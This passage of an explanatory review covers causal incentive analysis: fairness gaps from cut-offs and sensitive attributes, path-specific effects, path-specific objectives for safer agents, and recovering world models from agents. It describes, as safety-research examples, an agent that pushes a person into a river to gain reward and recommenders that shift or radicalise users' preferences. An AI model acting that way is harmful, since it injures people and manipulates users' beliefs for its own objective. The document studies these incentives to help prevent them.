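The gap can return if someone converts the scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the music school accepts everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5. Then it accepts exactly those who passed the initial test, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women. The gap is 0.05 whether or not the model uses gender.

One way to avoid this is to accept each student with a probability equal to their score, which keeps the groups' acceptance rates equal but leaves individual results partly to chance. Some tasks, such as setting the size of an insurance payment, don't need a cut-off.

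Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the part of a gap that comes from the cut-off. For a score $S$ and a cut-off $t$, they define the margin complement as the decision (1 or 0) minus the score:

$$M = \mathbb{1}(S \ge t) - S.$$

The gap in decisions is then the gap in average scores plus the gap in average margin complements. If 51% of men and 49% of women were hired in the past, and a company now hires everyone whose score is at least 0.5, it will hire all the men and none of the women. The past outcomes account for 2 percentage points of the resulting 100-point gap, and the cut-off accounts for the other 98. In the music example without gender, the scores account for 0.0405 of the 0.05 gap. When gender is included, the cut-off accounts for the whole gap.

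Plecko and Bareinboim also divide each part by causal route and apply the method to three real datasets. In the COMPAS data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, they found a statistically significant direct effect of race on the commercial risk score but not on recorded reoffending. A cut-off at 50% added to the differences along every route. In US census data, a rule that gave bonuses to people likely to earn above the median salary increased the direct advantage of being a man. Among intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, the direct effect of race made Black patients less likely to be selected for the closest monitoring, and the cut-off increased this effect. Effects through other variables, such as diagnoses, worked in the opposite direction.

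### How often the gap widens

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often the gap widens in models that meet the criteria. They used the *PyCID* library to generate random six-node models, 1,000 for each criterion. Among those that met the criterion for any loss, 20% had an introduced total variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Among those that met the conditions for P-admissible losses, 16% had one above 0.01 under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of nodes or arrows made little difference.

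These percentages suggest that the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. But they aren't estimates for real systems, whose probabilities aren't random, and a gap of 0.01 is small.

### When the labels are themselves in doubt

Introduced total variation compares a model's predictions with the labels. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) instead compare the predictions with the trait that matters, which they call the construct. For example, a court may want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but the data record only whether the police arrested people again. A model has "disparity amplification" if its predictions differ more between groups than the construct does.

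The construct usually can't be measured, so the right test depends on what we assume about it. If the labels are accurate, separation is enough to prevent amplification. Sufficiency is not enough under any assumption, because a model can satisfy it and still have a gap close to 1. Yeom and Tschantz suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in the labels is real, and require the gap in predictions to be no larger than the real part. For instance, if half of a 10-point gap in rearrests reflected policing, the predictions could differ by at most 5 points. With $\alpha = 1$ and yes-or-no predictions, this amounts to requiring that the model introduce no total variation.

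Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that rearrest data exaggerate racial differences in risk. They also found that common models amplified the racial bias in the COMPAS data they were trained on. If they are right about rearrests, a model trained on rearrest data would be unfair even if it introduced no total variation.

### Models that are not optimal

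The theorems concern optimal predictors, but real models can also widen gaps because they have learned badly. Researchers have measured this in image recognition since at least 2017. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined a well-known result from that year, in which a model exaggerated the association between gender and particular objects in photographs. The model classified 75.6% of the people as men, but only 71.2% were. Moving the classification cut-off to correct this reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

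Too little data on one group can have a similar effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained models to mark written answers from the California Science Test, using only a small sample to imitate a shortage of data. They compared the share of English learners who received top marks with the share of other students who did. On all five questions they studied, the gap was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points wider in the models' marks than in the human marks. Top-scoring answers by English learners were so rare that the models mostly learned what a good answer looks like from other students. Adding 20 synthetic answers in the style of English learners reduced the extra gap on four of the questions.

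Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical explanation in *When majority rules, minority loses*. When one group is much larger, standard training tends to produce a model that learns the majority's traits and neglects the minority's. They derive a lower bound on the extra training needed to correct this.

### Medical models with and without race

The closest real parallel to the music test comes from medicine. Doctors use a family history of colorectal cancer to judge a patient's own risk, but medical records of that history are less reliable for Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) reports data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants.

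Having no recorded family history, like failing the initial music test, means something different in each group. A model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race, the share of Black participants in the riskier half of the sample rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Interpreting family history better may not explain the whole increase, since the model could also use race to account for other differences in risk.

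Adding race had a very different effect in a model that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained it with cross-entropy on data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital. In the part of the data they used for testing, the hospital had admitted 43.5% of White patients and 28.4% of Black patients, a gap of 15.1 points. The error rates they report imply these gaps in the model's yes-or-no predictions:

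| | White patients | Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual admissions | 43.5% | 28.4% | 15.1 points |
| Predicted without race | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14.4 points |
| Predicted with race | 38.6% | 17.4% | 21.2 points |

The model without race introduced no total variation, while the one with race introduced about 6 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the scores, not to decisions made with a cut-off. Adding race also widened the gap in average scores by 5 points, as expected if the model without race had understated the gap in the labels. Overall accuracy stayed at 76.8%, but the model correctly predicted 43% of Black patients' admissions, down from 54%.

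Whether a model should reproduce a gap in its labels depends on what the labels record. These labels record past decisions to admit patients, which may themselves have been biased. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* instead uses labels that record cardiovascular events, which 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had within three years. According to that study, a model that left out race would understate the risk of a Black patient at average predicted risk by about 3 percentage points.

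Even a large change in predictions may have little effect on patients' health. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a calculator that doctors use to decide whether to test feverish young children for urinary infections. The newer version omits race and adds two other predictors. It identified infections in Black and other children at more equal rates, and it changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, 27 of them from no test to a test. But the estimated value of the outcomes (higher is better) was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. Neither this change nor the change in the gap between the groups was statistically significant.

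## How far can designers and auditors rely on these results?

The two fairness results suggest opposite fixes. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed removing an input from the university's grade predictor, and warned that giving it the applicant's race would lead to unfair behaviour. In 2022, Ashurst and colleagues showed that giving a model the sensitive attribute can stop it from widening a gap.

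The example of the made-up university applicants shows how both can be right. Once the university removes high school from the model's inputs, the model predicts 70 for everyone. If the university then adds race, the model predicts 75 for group A and 65 for group B. Changing an applicant's race changes the prediction by 10 points, so the model is counterfactually unfair. But the groups' actual grades also differ by 10 points on average, so the introduced total variation is zero.

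These two standards of fairness can disagree even when the labels have no gap. In the music example, adding gender closes the gap between the groups but leaves the model counterfactually unfair. Take a woman with high aptitude who fails the initial test. The model with gender gives her about 0.14. A man with the same aptitude would have passed, because every high-aptitude man does, so as a man she would have scored 0.907. (This calculation is not in the paper but follows from its numbers.)

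Without gender as an input, she would score 0.095, compared with 0.905 if she were a man, so the extra input helps her only slightly. It also makes more people's scores depend on gender. Suppose a low-aptitude student's test result doesn't depend on gender. Then only one woman in 20 would get a different score as a man in the model without gender, but every woman would in the model with gender. For example, low-aptitude women who fail get 0.14 in that model but would get 0.05 as men. The gains and losses cancel out in the group averages.

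The school could make the model counterfactually fair by removing both gender and the initial test. But the model would then predict 0.5 for everyone, and its mean squared error would rise from about 0.09 to 0.25. The school has to choose a standard of fairness before a diagram can help. Its choice may be limited, because developers sometimes leave out a sensitive attribute for legal reasons, as Ashurst and colleagues note.

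### Routes that look fair

An auditor may object to only some of an attribute's influence. In a 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, for example, the analysts treated a direct effect of gender as unfair but an effect through the applicant's department as fair.

A path-specific effect measures one part of the influence. Choose a set of routes $\mathcal{P}$ and change the attribute from $a_0$ to $a_1$, but let the change travel only along those routes. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had under $a_0$. Write $V_{\mathcal{P}}$ for the value that a variable $V$ then takes, and $V_0$ for its value when the attribute is simply $a_0$. The effect on $V$ is the average difference:

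$$PSE_{\mathcal{P}}(V) = \mathbb{E}[V_{\mathcal{P}} - V_0].$$

Ashurst and colleagues warn that a route can look fair and still carry an unfair effect. In their example, a model learns to imitate reviewers who score job applicants' CVs, but its only input is each applicant's degree, which is in either maths or statistics. The reviewers give 5 points for either degree, because the two are equally valuable, but they also add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates and women 80% of the statistics graduates.

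With squared error, the best prediction is the average score for each degree, which is $5 + 0.8 - 0.2 = 5.6$ for maths and $5 + 0.2 - 0.8 = 4.4$ for statistics. The model predicts lower scores for statisticians because more of them are women, although the reviewers valued both degrees equally. An auditor who had already accepted degree as a fair criterion would miss this.

The path-specific introduced effect is designed to detect it:

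$$PSIE_{\mathcal{P}} = |PSE_{\mathcal{P}}(\hat{Y})| - |PSE_{\mathcal{P}}(Y)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains the routes from gender through degree to the reviewers' score $Y$ and to the prediction $\hat{Y}$. With equal numbers of men and women, 80% of men and 20% of women have a maths degree. Changing gender therefore shifts the average prediction by $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$.

| | Reviewers' scores | Predictions | Change |
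|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of gender through degree | 0 | 0.72 | +0.72 |
| Overall gap between men and women | 2 | 0.72 | −1.28 |

An auditor who looked only at the overall gap would conclude that the model had made things fairer.

This can happen even when the reviewers are unbiased. Suppose they ignore gender but reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among the men. A model given only the degree would still give statisticians lower scores.

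A graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive introduced effect along $\mathcal{P}$ if and only if $\mathcal{P}$ contains a directed path from the attribute to the prediction through a requisite feature. Without such a path, an optimal predictor that uses only requisite features transmits no effect of the attribute along $\mathcal{P}$.

Some methods for fair machine learning stop a model from reproducing an effect along an unfair route, which can push the effect onto a route that looks fair. For example, if the CV model is also given gender, it can copy the reviewers exactly, with 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, whatever their degree. If its designers then forbid any direct effect of gender, the best remaining predictor uses degree as a stand-in for gender and predicts 5.6 and 4.4 again. The effect of gender through degree rises from zero to 0.72.

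Auditors will find path-specific effects harder to measure than introduced total variation, which they can estimate from group averages. For path-specific effects, they usually need the causal graph, and sometimes the exact functions behind it.

### Removing an incentive to influence something

Designers can also build path-specific effects into an agent's objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for parts of the environment they call delicate, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to write a good reward for a delicate variable, and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. In the beliefs example, designers reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through the person's beliefs, so they don't have to specify which beliefs are right.

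Let $Z$ be the delicate variable and $\bar{a}$ a default action. The agent's objective for an action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}],$$

the expected utility of $a$ if $Z$ had developed as it would have after the default action. The agent's real action can't change this imagined $Z$, so no directed path runs from the action through $Z$ to the objective. By the 2021 criterion, the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

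Designers can fill in the imagined $Z$ by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how $Z$ changes by itself, or holding $Z$ at its current value. The redesigned recommender from 2021, with its separately trained model of the user, holds $Z$ fixed.

In the paper's main example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river.

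| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1; task ends | Reward 1; task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; task ends |
| Push the person | Person falls into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. Under a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, pushing doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. It can still respond to changes it didn't plan, so it takes the short way if the person falls in by accident.

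Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Armstrong and Gorman made a related objection in 2021, that an agent may systematically influence a variable that carries information about its utility, even if it has no incentive to control that variable. For instance, the posts a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that radicalize them. Farquhar and colleagues accept the point and add that several earlier methods have the same unacknowledged weakness. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly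 stable, since people's preferences already withstand competing pressures, but Farquhar and colleagues have no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

The method also requires someone to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly an ethical question, and to observe those variables, which is hard when they are beliefs. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect. Designers can compute it with a simulator, but only if they can build one that is accurate enough.

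### What a diagram can rule out

All of these methods depend on having the right graph. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, but argued that many arrows follow from design choices about the agent and its objective. This argument is good for arrows into a decision, since designers choose the inputs, but less convincing for an arrow such as the one from race to high school, which describes society.

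Auditors can sometimes get the diagram's arrows from expert knowledge or earlier studies. They might know that ability affects both test scores and job performance without being able to measure ability. They can then examine a system that nobody has built yet, or one whose owner won't share its outputs.

Even with a correct graph, the criteria can only rule out an incentive, and an auditor also needs the probabilities to confirm one. In the simulation by Ashurst and colleagues, for example, most models that met a criterion for introduced total variation had no gap above 0.01.

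Ruling out an incentive guarantees only that some optimal policy lacks the unwanted property. Other optimal policies may still have it. Suppose a model trained with zero-one loss has to classify applicants who are equally likely to pass or fail. Predicting that the men will pass and the women will fail would not increase its expected loss, even if the graph rules out any incentive to do so. A real model may also not be optimal, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

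In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that studying incentives helps people predict a system's behaviour without fully understanding its internal workings. They concede that a graph gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the criteria for a single decision can fail when several agents adapt to one another.

In one of their examples, a training method uses an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to score them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which doesn't depend on what the action then does to the environment, so by the single-decision criterion the actor has no incentive to control the environment. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so an actor trained to get high scores behaves as if it were trying to control the environment. An auditor who analysed the actor by itself would miss this behaviour.

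### Getting the graph from the agent

Causal models are hard to learn from data, and some critics doubt that methods based on them are practical (Fawkes et al., 2022; Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022). But in later work, Everitt and Jonathan Richens, both of Google DeepMind, argue that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, which people could then extract.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that make one decision and can't affect their environment, such as a system that sorts patients by risk. Suppose such an agent still performs well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, as long as it knows what has changed. Then, in almost every task where the best decision depends on the environment, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility. Richens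 and Everitt prove this by combining changes in different proportions and finding where the agent's decision switches. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may lack some weak causal links.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment with side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

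Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. Everitt is again an author. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to $n$ goals, with at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance of success. Let $P$ be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

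$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075. The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. If a capable agent would rather bet that a switch will work more than 60 times in 100 than bet that it won't, the switch probably works at least about 60% of the time.

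This result doesn't require optimal behaviour. Richens and colleagues tested the method in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer sequences.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. It also excludes agents that pursue only immediate results, which can be optimal without learning any of these probabilities. It shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

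Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could support safety methods such as path-specific objectives. But their method may not recover the causal arrows that incentive analysis needs because, as they note, the probabilities of moving between states usually can't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The 2024 method recovers such arrows, but its proof doesn't cover agents that affect their environment, such as recommender systems. Judging by its title, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to these agents.

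Both methods also take the agent's goal as given, so they can't help an auditor who doesn't know what a system is optimizing. They are of limited use to designers, who want to know about an agent's incentives before they build it.

### Language models and their incentives

Language models often work on tasks whose payoffs played no part in their training, so they may not respond to those payoffs as theory predicts. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose between relying on local information and making a query while the experimenters varied its private share of the payoff. In one condition, it switched to querying at a share of about 0.330, close to the 0.350 that theory predicted. When the two options had equal value, it made the query 68.9% of the time, a preference that the payoffs can't explain.

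Merely describing an incentive seems to have much less effect. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares incentives that changed the payoffs, such as a penalty in a bargaining task, with prompts that only restated a goal the model already had. The restatements made little difference in any of the four tasks that used them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) likewise found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on success across 240 runs with two models ($p = 0.62$).

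These results are compatible with the theory. A sentence that doesn't change any payoff adds no path to the utility in the diagram, so an optimal agent can ignore it. Su also found that a policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But extra resources would help a model even if it didn't respond to incentives, so this result doesn't show that it did.

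Su calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues descriptive because it identifies the incentives a system already has but doesn't provide a way to change the system's behaviour. Path-specific objectives partly address this by changing what the agent optimizes, which removes an incentive. In their forum post, Everitt and colleagues list the broader problem of making agents respond appropriately, which they call "causal mechanism design", as future work.
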